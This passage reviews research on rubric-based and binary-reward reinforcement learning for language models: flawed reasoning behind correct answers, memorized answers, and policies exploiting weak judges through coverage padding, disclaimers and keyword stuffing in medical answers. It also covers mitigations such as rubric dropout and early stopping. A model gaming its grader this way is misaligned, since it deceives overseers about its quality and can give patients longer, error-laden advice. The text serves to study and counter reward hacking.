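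*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides more relevant evidence about training. A language-model judge found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the solutions that reached the correct answer, across three open models. The researchers then trained one of the models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a binary reward. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct-answer solutions stayed near 30% throughout.

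There is a serious counterargument, which Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, state as a theorem. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a sound attempt reaches the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that an unsound one does. With a binary reward, the mean of a large group is $\mu=p\alpha+(1-p)\beta$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages under GRPO are

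$$\text{sound: }\frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma}=\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\qquad\text{unsound: }\frac{\beta-\mu}{\sigma}=-\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, so $\alpha>\beta$. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more likely on average, even though the grader never checks the reasoning.

The weakness is that $\beta$ averages over very different kinds of unsound reasoning. Suppose 30% of attempts are sound and succeed 90% of the time. In another 20%, the model recalls the answer and surrounds it with invalid steps, and these attempts succeed 95% of the time. The remaining 50% are flawed in other ways and succeed 10% of the time. The unsound attempts together succeed only 34% of the time, so the theorem applies. But the mean reward is 0.51, and the average advantages are +0.78 for the sound attempts, +0.88 for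 the recalled answers and −0.82 for the rest. Binary grading therefore reinforces unsound reasoning that usually gives the right answer, while discouraging the rest. Wen and colleagues accept that training can reinforce biases that happen to give right answers.

Their experiments do support the average claim. They compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with the same model after training on binary rewards, allowing each up to 1,024 attempts at every problem on AIME 2024 and 2025. With enough attempts, the base model matched the trained one in correct answers, but it stayed well behind when a judge also required sound reasoning. In the researchers' own training run, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose slowly but steadily, unlike the flat 30% in *FAPO*. The two runs used different models and judges, which may account for the disagreement. Even in the more favourable run,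 many solutions to the easier problems were flawed after the model was getting almost all the answers right.

The single mark also unfairly denies credit for correct steps in solutions that reach a wrong answer. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that about half the steps in such solutions were correct.

### Recalled answers

A miracle step looks like what a model would write if it already had the answer and was filling in steps to precede it. To test whether the model had the answer beforehand, Yuan and colleagues had it answer problems without any reasoning. The correct answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems on which it had produced miracle steps, and for 63% of those with other false positives. They suspect that the model remembers some of these answers from pretraining, its initial training on a huge collection of text.

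However, 64 candidates is a generous allowance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with a rough idea of the answer's size could include the right one without having seen the problem. Yuan and colleagues call the link with memorization correlational for this sort of reason, and list easy problems, guessable answers and approximation as other possible explanations. The 63% also means that a directly available answer often occurs alongside other kinds of flaw.

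Other researchers have stronger evidence of memorization in related models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a standard benchmark. The model reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. When given the first 60% of AIME problems, it completed six of the 30 from 2024 and none from 2025.

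Wu and colleagues also trained the Qwen model with rewards assigned at random, and its MATH-500 score still rose. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, studied a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with random or incorrect rewards. They found components in its middle layers that trigger the recall of memorized answers, and by scaling them they could raise or lower the model's performance on leaked problems. This is causal evidence of recall, but the study did not address miracle steps under correct binary grading. They also found that Qwen3-8B completes truncated problems in the same way, which suggests memorization. Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen3 model and evaluated it partly on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, so memorization is a plausible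 explanation for at least some of its miracle steps.

### Ten points for the reasoning

Yuan and colleagues replaced the binary mark with a score from their Rubric Reward Model. Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote a separate 10-point rubric for every training problem. The example in its instructions, a proof that four given points form a square, suggests 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for calculating and verifying the necessary properties, and 3 for connecting them to the conclusion. A proof that only shows four equal sides can't get full marks, because a rhombus has those too. Other requirements address particular kinds of false positive. One is an explicit link between each step and the next, to prevent miracle steps.

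The rubrics were meant to accept any valid method. Gemini's instructions prohibited separate criteria for particular methods, so a proof from the diagonals of the square should score as well as one from its sides. But the rubric for the sum that came to 2318 gave points for three intermediate totals that someone who correctly listed and added all 46 numbers would never write down. The researchers gave the reference answers a smaller role, using them to discard problems that Gemini got wrong. They concede that the fixed scorer may still undervalue valid but unfamiliar reasoning as the policy improves.

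Gemini then scored a large set of sample solutions from 0 to 10, and a 4-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce those scores. It first learned by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$R=1-\frac{|s_{\text{pred}}-s_{\text{target}}|}{10}$$

where $s_{\text{pred}}$ is its own score and $s_{\text{target}}$ is Gemini's. The finished scorer reads the problem, the rubric and a solution, writes an analysis and gives one overall mark. Its prompt has no place for the reference answer, so it learns the correct result only if the rubric happens to state it. A good attempt with a wrong conclusion can therefore earn points.

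The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, on about 9,000 problems with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is an older relative of GRPO that compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of a group average. They trained a second copy the same way, but with a binary reward.

### Fewer miracles, more harmless slips

The main measure was Verified Pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts has both the right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the policy trained with binary grading scored 26.7% and the one trained with a rubric scored 62.6%, or roughly 8 and 19 of the 30 problems. Few users would sample that many solutions, so the score mostly measures how many problems the policy can ever solve soundly. The rubric-trained policy also did better on all four benchmarks when only the final answer counted. This matters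 because a policy can't get a final answer right just by imitating the style of careful reasoning.

The kinds of error changed as well. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer derivations with more opportunities for mistakes.

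One problem they reproduce shows both changes. Each round reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. The binary-trained policy counted each of the three movements as a whole round, so it reversed two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer because two rounds return any point to its starting position. The rubric-trained policy found and used this fact, then added an unnecessary check in which it wrote (7, 1) for a point that should be (7, 3). Both solutions count as false positives, though the second is clearly better mathematics.

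However, the error counts cover only solutions to which Gemini gave less than full rubric marks. Yuan and colleagues reason that a rubric reward could never have corrected a false positive with a perfect score. But training on the rubric would favour those errors, and the count would also fall if the policy had learned to disguise its miracle steps.

The researchers found such errors when they tested the scorer. Of the solutions it scored 0, 98.2% were false positives, compared with 17.6% of those it scored 10. The score is informative, and it identified false positives better than a similar-sized model that had only a description of the six types. Still, a policy could earn full marks on every problem and be unsound on about one in six. That share might grow during training, because training rewards unsound solutions that the scorer misses.

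### Gemini as author, teacher and judge

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores for training the scorer and judged the final reasoning, so the policy might have learned to satisfy Gemini rather than to reason soundly. To address this concern, Yuan and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with those of human annotators on 859 solutions. The annotators agreed with 462 of the 471 solutions that Gemini accepted. They also considered 93 of the solutions it rejected to be sound, so Gemini was stricter than the annotators.

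The judge also didn't favour the rubric-trained policy. It wrongly accepted one of 153 flawed solutions from that policy and eight of 152 from the binary-trained policy, and it rejected about a sixth of the sound solutions from each. In another check, people reviewed 1,320 of its rubric scores and found 12 too high and seven too low. These results are good evidence that the improvement didn't come from a biased judge.

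By the same human labels, 38% of the binary-trained policy's solutions were flawed (152 of 403), compared with 33% of the rubric-trained policy's (153 of 457), a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers collected this sample to test the judge, not to estimate error rates, and the labels don't distinguish harmless slips from miracle steps. Still, this comparison doesn't depend on Gemini's verdicts, and the gap is much smaller than the one between 26.7% and 62.6%.

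The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the rubrics from the effect of having a much stronger model as a teacher. The obvious control is to have Gemini score the reasoning without a rubric. Yuan and colleagues estimated that scoring every step this way would take about 200 Gemini calls per problem instead of one, and judged it too expensive.

### Longer solutions

The rubric-trained policy wrote longer solutions as training went on, which could indicate coverage padding. Yuan and colleagues reject that interpretation because longer solutions were somewhat less likely to be verified as correct (correlation −0.24).

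This doesn't settle whether the policy pads its solutions. Padding helps the policy if extra length raises the rubric score, but the reported correlation is between length and correctness. If longer solutions scored higher but were sound less often, that would suggest padding. Harder problems also tend to produce longer and less successful solutions, which could create a negative correlation whether or not the policy pads. A better test would add irrelevant steps to finished solutions and score them again, much as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did with clinical answers.

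The gains in final-answer accuracy are a better defence, since padding alone wouldn't produce them. There could still be some padding alongside real improvement, and the solution to the reflection problem contains a little. It includes the unnecessary check and a starting point of (3, 5) that isn't in the problem as printed and is never used.

### Penalizing flaws without partial credit

A grader can penalize false positives without giving any credit to wrong answers. In *FAPO*, Ding and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a correct answer with flawed reasoning, and −1 for a wrong answer. They identified the flawed reasoning with a 4-billion-parameter model they had trained to find errors.

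They set the middle value at 0 because they had found that flawed solutions help early in training, when the policy can't yet produce sound ones. With this value, training reinforces flawed attempts when wrong attempts outnumber sound ones, and discourages them once sound attempts outnumber wrong ones. In a group of eight with five wrong attempts, two flawed and one sound, for example, the mean reward is −0.5, so the flawed attempts score above average. With five sound, two flawed and one wrong, the mean is +0.5 and the flawed attempts score below it. Compared with ordinary binary training, this reward lowered the share of flawed solutions and improved accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, without making the answers longer. Much of the benefit that Yuan and colleagues found may therefore come from having a judge read the reasoning at all, rather than from awarding points for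 parts of it.

*FAPO* also reports testing a denser reward, meant to encourage sound reasoning, based on the proportion of correct steps before the first error. It helped early on, but then progress stalled because the policy had learned to write only the steps it was most confident of and jump to its answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) likewise dropped a judge's partial credit for preliminary steps after a binary reward gave better results. The proportion of correct steps measures precision, so leaving out a doubtful step can raise it, just as adding a sentence can raise a rubric score based on recall.

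## Medical and science answers trained on rubric points

Open-ended medical questions lack the final answer that limits padding in mathematics. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on these and on science questions. Their Scale AI study is the most detailed record so far of coverage padding during training.

### Thirty items for a red foot

The rubric items used in training came from RubricHub, a public collection of about 110,000 questions with rubrics. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models wrote the items in three rounds. In the first, a model wrote items from a question and a reference answer, with instructions to cover everything needed to recreate that answer's strengths. The second round merged the lists from different models, combining items only if they meant exactly the same thing. In the third, a model compared two of the best answers and added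 stricter items that might tell them apart.

One published rubric is for a patient whose foot, after ankle surgery, turns red when it is on the floor. Its 30 items are worth 228 points. Four of them, worth 38 points together, reward saying that gravity makes blood pool in the lowered foot. Five items, worth 42 points together, require particular terms or formatting that an answer could leave out and still help the patient perfectly well. One of the five is also a gravity item, and it requires the exact phrase "dependent rubor", the medical name for such redness. The others require the exact term "vasomotor instability", a disclaimer with the sentence "I am an AI assistant", a numbered list with bold headings, and a section titled "What to Expect Next".

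Only one item, worth 8 points, is purely about what the answer must not do. The answer must not contradict the surgeon's instructions or encourage the patient to ignore worsening symptoms. The rubric doesn't address length, and it covers false statements only through a passing mention of accuracy in an item about plain language.

Li and colleagues deliberately left out penalty items. When they added them, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the medical rubrics scored 63.2 on HealthBench instead of 66.2, which they attributed to the judge's poor accuracy on negative items. Leaving the penalties out was reasonable given that result, but HealthBench also mostly rewards answers for what they include, so it was not a good test of what the penalties might have prevented.

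### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using GRPO with 16 answers per prompt. They did one training run for each combination of question type (medical or science) and judge (weak or strong), four in total. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model that Li and colleagues also chose for their own training.

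To provide a reference, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same items. On answers from the untrained model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of items in both fields. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science. The researchers saved copies of the policy (checkpoints) during training and had the panel re-mark each checkpoint's answers to a fixed set of 300 prompts.

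Their main measure, the exploitation rate, concerns only the items that a policy has newly gained. Take the items that the training judge credits at this checkpoint but did not credit at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of their points that belongs to items all three panel models reject. For item $j$ of prompt $i$, let $w_{ij}$ be its points. Let $n_{ij}^{(t)}$ be 1 if the judge newly credits the item at checkpoint $t$, and let $J_{ij}^{(t)}$ be 1 if the whole panel marks it as not met. Both are otherwise 0. Then

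$$E^{(t)}=\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,n_{ij}^{(t)}\,J_{ij}^{(t)}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,n_{ij}^{(t)}}$$

If a policy gains three items worth 10, 8 and 7 points, and the whole panel rejects only the first, the rate is 10/25, or 40%. An item doesn't count as exploited if even one panel model accepts it, which makes the measure conservative.

| Run | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate | Growth in answer length |
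|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% | 4.1 times |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 2.8 times |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% | 2.4 times |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend | 1.6 times |

By the end of the weak-judge run in medicine, then, about two thirds of the newly won points were undeserved.

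The starting levels need careful interpretation because random mistakes by the judge also produce a positive rate. Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical items and wrongly refused 6.8%. The panel gave the untrained model about a quarter of the points, so the judge would credit roughly 28% of items. More than a third of those credits would be wrong, close to the 39% at the first checkpoint. The same rough calculation gives 18% for the strong judge, in the middle of its range. So in medicine, the level mostly reflects the judge's ordinary error, and the rise from 39% to 65% is the evidence of hacking. For the weak judge in science, the calculation gives only 43%, well below the 63% at the start. Newly credited items may be harder to mark than average because the judge had previously refused them, or the policy may have found the judge's weaknesses very early.

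Larger policies behaved the same way. With the weak medical judge, models of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the panel gave them higher scores overall.

HealthBench provides an outside check because it has its own items and a different grader, GPT-4.1. On 1,000 of its conversations, the untrained model scored 21.4%. The policy trained with the weak judge reached 29.3% at step 200 but slipped to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain while its training reward kept rising. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that score. On this measure, even training with the weak judge improved the policy overall. Exploitation mostly replaced further improvement and undid only a little of what the policy had already learned.

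### How the judges went wrong

To find out why the judges gave undeserved credit, Mahmoud and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 each wrongly credited item with the judge's and the panel's explanations. For each item, it wrote one sentence on what the judge had failed to enforce, without mentioning the subject matter, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into types. The foot rubric and some invented answers can illustrate the three main types.

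In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a compound item. For example, one item in the foot rubric requires an answer to describe blood pooling in the lowered foot and to contrast this with raising it. A judge makes this error if it awards the item's 8 points to an answer that only describes the pooling.

In 34.6% of cases, the judge counted implied content as stated. For example, one rubric item requires the answer to say that the patient feels no pain and that this is a good sign. If an answer says only that infection looks unlikely, a generous judge could infer the rest even though the answer doesn't state it.

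In the remaining 29.4%, the judge mistook a statement on the same topic for the required claim. The item on "vasomotor instability" requires an explanation that time in a cast has slowed the nerves' control of the blood vessels. An answer that gives "poor circulation after surgery" as the cause is on topic but vaguer. This is the least common of the three and the closest to keyword stuffing.

These error types overlap. If an item asks for a recommendation with a reason and the answer omits the reason, the error could count as a partly met compound item, though the taxonomy lists missing support under implied content. The near-even split is therefore weak evidence of which weakness matters most. A more informative result is that the strong judge made fewer errors than the weak one but in nearly the same mix, so part of the problem probably lies in the items. RubricHub's rules require every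 item to test one thing, yet many items in the foot rubric test two or three.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that earlier work documents such failures but overlooks what makes judges vulnerable to them. It addresses this gap with a testbed in which known biases are planted in a judge to study how models learn to exploit them during training. The criticism is fair to make of the taxonomy, which describes the judge's mistakes without explaining them.

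### Preferred with the rubric, rejected without it

A perfect judge would reduce the exploitation rate to zero but would not fix the rubric's omissions. To measure the effect of those omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the final policy from the strong-judge medical run with the untrained model on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. In the comparison without the rubric, they gave the panel models each pair of answers in both orders and had them rate each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

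The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. Since the same models made both judgments, the reversal must come from what they were asked to consider. Without the rubric, each model individually preferred the untrained model on between 68% and 73% of prompts.

| Quality, rated without the rubric | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench questions |
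|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The policy got better at the quality the rubric mostly measures, and worse or no better at everything else. The decline was much smaller on HealthBench questions. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but that can't explain the ratings in the last column, because the policy had never trained on those rubrics and the judges didn't see them. Length is a more likely explanation, since the policy's answers grew 1.7 times longer on HealthBench and 2.8 times longer on the RubricHub questions.

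Training with a stronger judge reduced the damage. In ratings by GPT-5.4 alone, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one. The science run with the strong judge came closest to parity, but its policy still won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

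### Nine tenths of the points for presence

The foot rubric is typical of the collection. A language model sorted all 12,956 items for the 500 prompts by what the judge had to check. Presence items held 90.2% of the weight and absence items held 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. The last two columns of the table below show the share of each category's points that the panel awarded.

| What the item asks for | Share of weight | Untrained | Trained |
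|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of things, such as symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Freedom from error | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoidance of a named fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can append to almost any medical answer without knowing any medicine. They account for a twelfth of the weight but more than a fifth of the policy's total gain. Topic mentions and lists came next. Specific statements improved least among the items about facts, perhaps because they are the hardest to guess, but they carry so much weight that they supplied nearly half the gain. The panel had checked that these statements were in the answers, so much of what the policy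 added was what the rubric's writers wanted.

By contrast, the share of points earned on absence items fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. These items carried so little weight that the policy lost almost no marks by ignoring them. The 6.3-point fall in avoiding named faults lowered its score by about 0.3% of the total marks.

A judge that marks items as met or not met cannot correct the imbalance, because it gives zero both for a false statement about an item and for leaving the item out, as *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out. When a policy is uncertain about a drug's dose, a wrong guess therefore doesn't lower its score unless the false number violates another item.

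### More claims and more false ones

During the medical run with the strong judge, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Researchers at Scale extracted the factual claims from answers at eight checkpoints and found that both the total number of claims and the number of incorrect ones rose.

They then asked whether answers that met more presence items also contained more errors. Comparing different prompts is misleading because hard questions lead to both fewer met items and more errors. They therefore subtracted each prompt's average and looked only at how its answers changed during training. After this adjustment, the share of presence points earned correlated with length (0.53), the number of claims (0.44) and the number of incorrect claims (0.20). Absence items showed no correlation with length and a slightly negative one with incorrect claims (−0.08).

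The correlation between presence points and the error rate, the share of claims that were wrong, was −0.01. Answers that earned more presence points had more errors because they made more claims, each about as reliable as the claims in other answers. The fall of 0.85 in factual correctness therefore doesn't show that the policy's individual claims became less reliable. The judges' instructions defined that scale mostly by counting errors, with 7 for none, 5 for one or two, 3 for three or four and 1 for many. An answer with ten claims and one error would score 5, while one with 30 claims and three errors would score 3, despite an identical error rate. A patient would still have good reason to prefer the answer with one error.

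In other settings, the error rate does rise with length. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that 94.5% of the claims in model-written biographies were correct when the model had to write 100 words, and 90.5% at about 500 words. If the number of claims is proportional to length, the longer biographies contain eight to nine times as many false claims as the shorter ones.

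These correlations don't establish that the rubric caused the errors, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. Subtracting each prompt's average controls for the difficulty of the question but not for training progress. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate, whether or not one causes the other. A convincing test would be to retrain with a different balance of rubric items.

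### Whether the judges simply dislike length

Ratings for conciseness fell almost three times as far as those for any other quality, so the overall preference for the untrained model might be little more than a preference for short answers. The judges' instructions encouraged that preference. They listed conciseness as one of the five qualities to rate and included a rule that a long list with several errors should score below a short, accurate answer.

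By default, model judges more often favour longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five and found that most preferred the longer of two answers, while only Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter. When the longer answer was more complete, all five usually chose it. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences between long answers, suggests that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 may favour long answers where people had picked short ones. These models are older than the panel's, but the findings make a built-in bias against length an unlikely explanation, while the panel's instructions remain a plausible one.

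How much the padding matters then depends on how much one charges for length, as it did for the fact lists at TREC. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives a correction that developers now apply to two versions of HealthBench. If $s$ is the score from 0 to 1 and $\ell$ the answer's length in characters, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{len}}=s-c\,(\ell-2000)$$

with $c=7.84\times10^{-5}$ for HealthBench Hard and $2.94\times10^{-5}$ for HealthBench Professional. Neither value was meant for the standard HealthBench questions that Mahmoud and colleagues used, but they give an idea of the range. In the evaluation where they also recorded length, training with the strong judge raised the score from 0.212 to 0.308 and the average answer from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. At the lower charge, the corrected score rises from 0.210 to 0.266, so more than half of the gain survives. At the higher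 charge it falls from 0.207 to 0.195, and the trained policy is slightly worse than the untrained one.

### Other seeds and other judges

Computing costs limited Mahmoud and colleagues to one training run per condition, so their error margins cover the choice of evaluation prompts but not variation between training runs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* fills much of this gap. It trained newer Qwen models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, three times each on RubricHub's medical questions with a different judge. It then scored them on HealthBench's ordinary items and on a separate set that physicians had agreed on, which assess whether an answer makes the right decision for the particular user.

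For the smaller model, the score on the ordinary items rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while that on the physicians' items fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The fall occurred in every run at both model sizes. One prompt was "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' items, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

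The same study tested whether length was to blame. Halving the maximum length made the answers 42% shorter but raised the score on the physicians' items only to 27.1, and the researchers conclude that length isn't the cause. However, the shortened answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's 3,000. The experiment therefore shows that moderate shortening does little to help, but not what would happen at the untrained model's length. In another variant, a strong penalty for drifting from the untrained model kept answers to about 4,100 characters and the score at 49.3, but that policy had also learned very little.

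Judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model in medicine here, in 66% of decided comparisons for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 94% for GPT-5.6-luna. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in only 1% of decided comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 90%. The trained answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges evidently weighed these qualities differently. The science result of Mahmoud and colleagues may therefore depend heavily on the judge. In creative and practical writing, both judges overwhelmingly preferred the trained policy, even though it was trained on RubricHub items added up in the same way. Partial credit from presence items doesn't always make answers worse, and medicine may be close to the worst case.

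The two studies disagree about the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to what the rubrics leave out, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* to the adding up of separate items. Both explanations fit the foot rubric, where a policy could get 42 points for terms and formatting and no item would deduct points for the extra text. Deciding between them requires experiments that change the reward.

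Both studies also rely on models to judge the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 item marks in each field, using other rubrics and answers from GPT-4. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100. In medicine, the panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, the strong judge 80.2 and the weak judge 76.3. By this test, the panel was no closer to the experts than the strong judge it was meant to check, so some of the strong judge's 15–21% exploitation rate could be the panel's error. The rise under the weak judge is harder to attribute to panel error, because the panel's standard stayed the same. However, the experts marked only single items, and no comparable human check supports the preference for the untrained model's answers when judged as a whole.

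### When to stop training

A trainer who can't afford a panel needs some other way to notice that a policy has begun to exploit its judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure they call the self-internalization gap, which requires no judge at all. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric into the policy's instructions and let it write answers. They then compute how probable those answers are for the same policy with the rubric and without it. If $\ell_{\text{rubric}}$ and $\ell_{\text{prompt}}$ are the average log-probabilities in the two cases, the gap is

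$$\Delta=\ell_{\text{prompt}}-\ell_{\text{rubric}}$$

With this sign convention, $\Delta$ is normally negative. It rises towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would have written with it.

The panel gave the untrained model 75% of the medical points when the model could see the rubric items and 25% when it couldn't. Training on the weak judge's scores never brought the policy above 38% without the rubric. The model could evidently write most of what the items required from the start, and mainly didn't know which points they would cover. Such a policy can improve by learning what good medical answers contain, but also by mentioning more of what some item might name. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), a later Scale AI paper, uses the same contrast for training, with the model that sees the rubric acting as the teacher for the model that doesn't.

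The gap worked well as a stopping signal. Its correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 within each of the four runs. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped improving around the middle of training, at about the time the panel's score peaked, whereas following the judge's own score would have meant training to the end. Across the three model sizes, stopping at the highest value of $\Delta$ lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score, while stopping at the judge's highest score lost between 0.45 and 1.81. This saving is small compared with the 13 points that the 7-billion-parameter policy had gained in medicine.

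The gap also depends on the rubric as much as the reward does. It can be used to detect a policy that is fooling its judge, but not one that is satisfying a poor rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, $\Delta$ kept improving almost to the end, and selecting by $\Delta$ would have picked the policy whose answers the panel, judging without seeing the rubric, liked less than the untrained model's.

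## Changing the rubric reward to resist padding

Stopping training early limits the harm from a bad reward but doesn't change the reward. Several groups have tried to change it while keeping partial credit. Some of their remedies address the judge's errors, and others address the rubric's omissions. The evidence is much better for the first kind.

### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the exploitation of a rubric as a form of overfitting. Inside a neural network, a common cure for overfitting is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step so that no part can rely on another. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, a Scale AI paper, do the same to rubric items. At each step they drop a random share $f$ of the items, usually 30% or 50%, keep at least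 three, and compute the reward from the rest:

$$\tilde R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j m_j w_j s_j(x,y)}{\sum_j m_j w_j}$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if item $j$ is kept and 0 if it is dropped. All answers in a group share the same selection, because otherwise an answer could score higher just by getting easier items.

Suppose a rubric has six items. One gives 4 points for a well-organized answer, and the other five give 1 point each for particular facts. Answer A fills in a fixed template of headings and earns only the 4 points. Answer B contains three of the facts and earns 3 points. If A and B make up the whole group, the full rubric gives A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1 at every step.

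Dropping three of the six items at random gives 20 equally likely selections. The organization item remains in ten of them, and A wins. In the other ten, A scores zero and B has at least one of the three remaining facts, so B wins. Each answer's average advantage is now zero, so the template is no longer reliably rewarded.

This result depends on GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which ignores how large a win is. Yang and colleagues calculate the effect before that division. Let $\delta_j$ be the difference between an answer's mark on item $j$ and the group's average mark. The answer's lead is then $u=\sum_j w_j\delta_j$, and if each item drops out independently with probability $f$, the lead on the remaining items, $u(m)$, has

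$$\mathbb E[u(m)]=(1-f)\,u\qquad \text{Var}[u(m)]=f(1-f)\sum_j w_j^2\delta_j^2$$

Every answer's expected lead shrinks by the same factor, so dropout mainly adds noise. The noise is largest when a lead comes from one heavily weighted item, as A's does. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

By the same reasoning, dropout should do little against coverage padding. If every item rewards presence, adding text can't lower the score under any selection of items. An answer C that lists everything possibly relevant, and so includes B's three facts, gets the same marks as B under all 20 selections. Dropout has the least effect on a lead built from many small items, which padding can produce.

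### A second judge and other rubrics

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub's medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. To measure hacking independently of the training judge and rubrics, they tested each model every 20 steps on the Hard version of HealthBench or on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, both of which have their own rubrics. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much per token, both graded the answers. A constant bias in either judge would only shift its scores over training by a fixed amount, so the researchers looked for a widening gap between the two judges' scores.

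The two judges' scores diverged. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600. The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and field | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
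|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Without dropout, the 8B science policy peaked at 67.5%, so stopping there would have helped more than dropout did later in training. In medicine, the training judge overrated the 8B policy by 38 points with half the items dropped, compared with 40 without dropout. Dropping 60% of the items gave a slightly lower score than dropping none.

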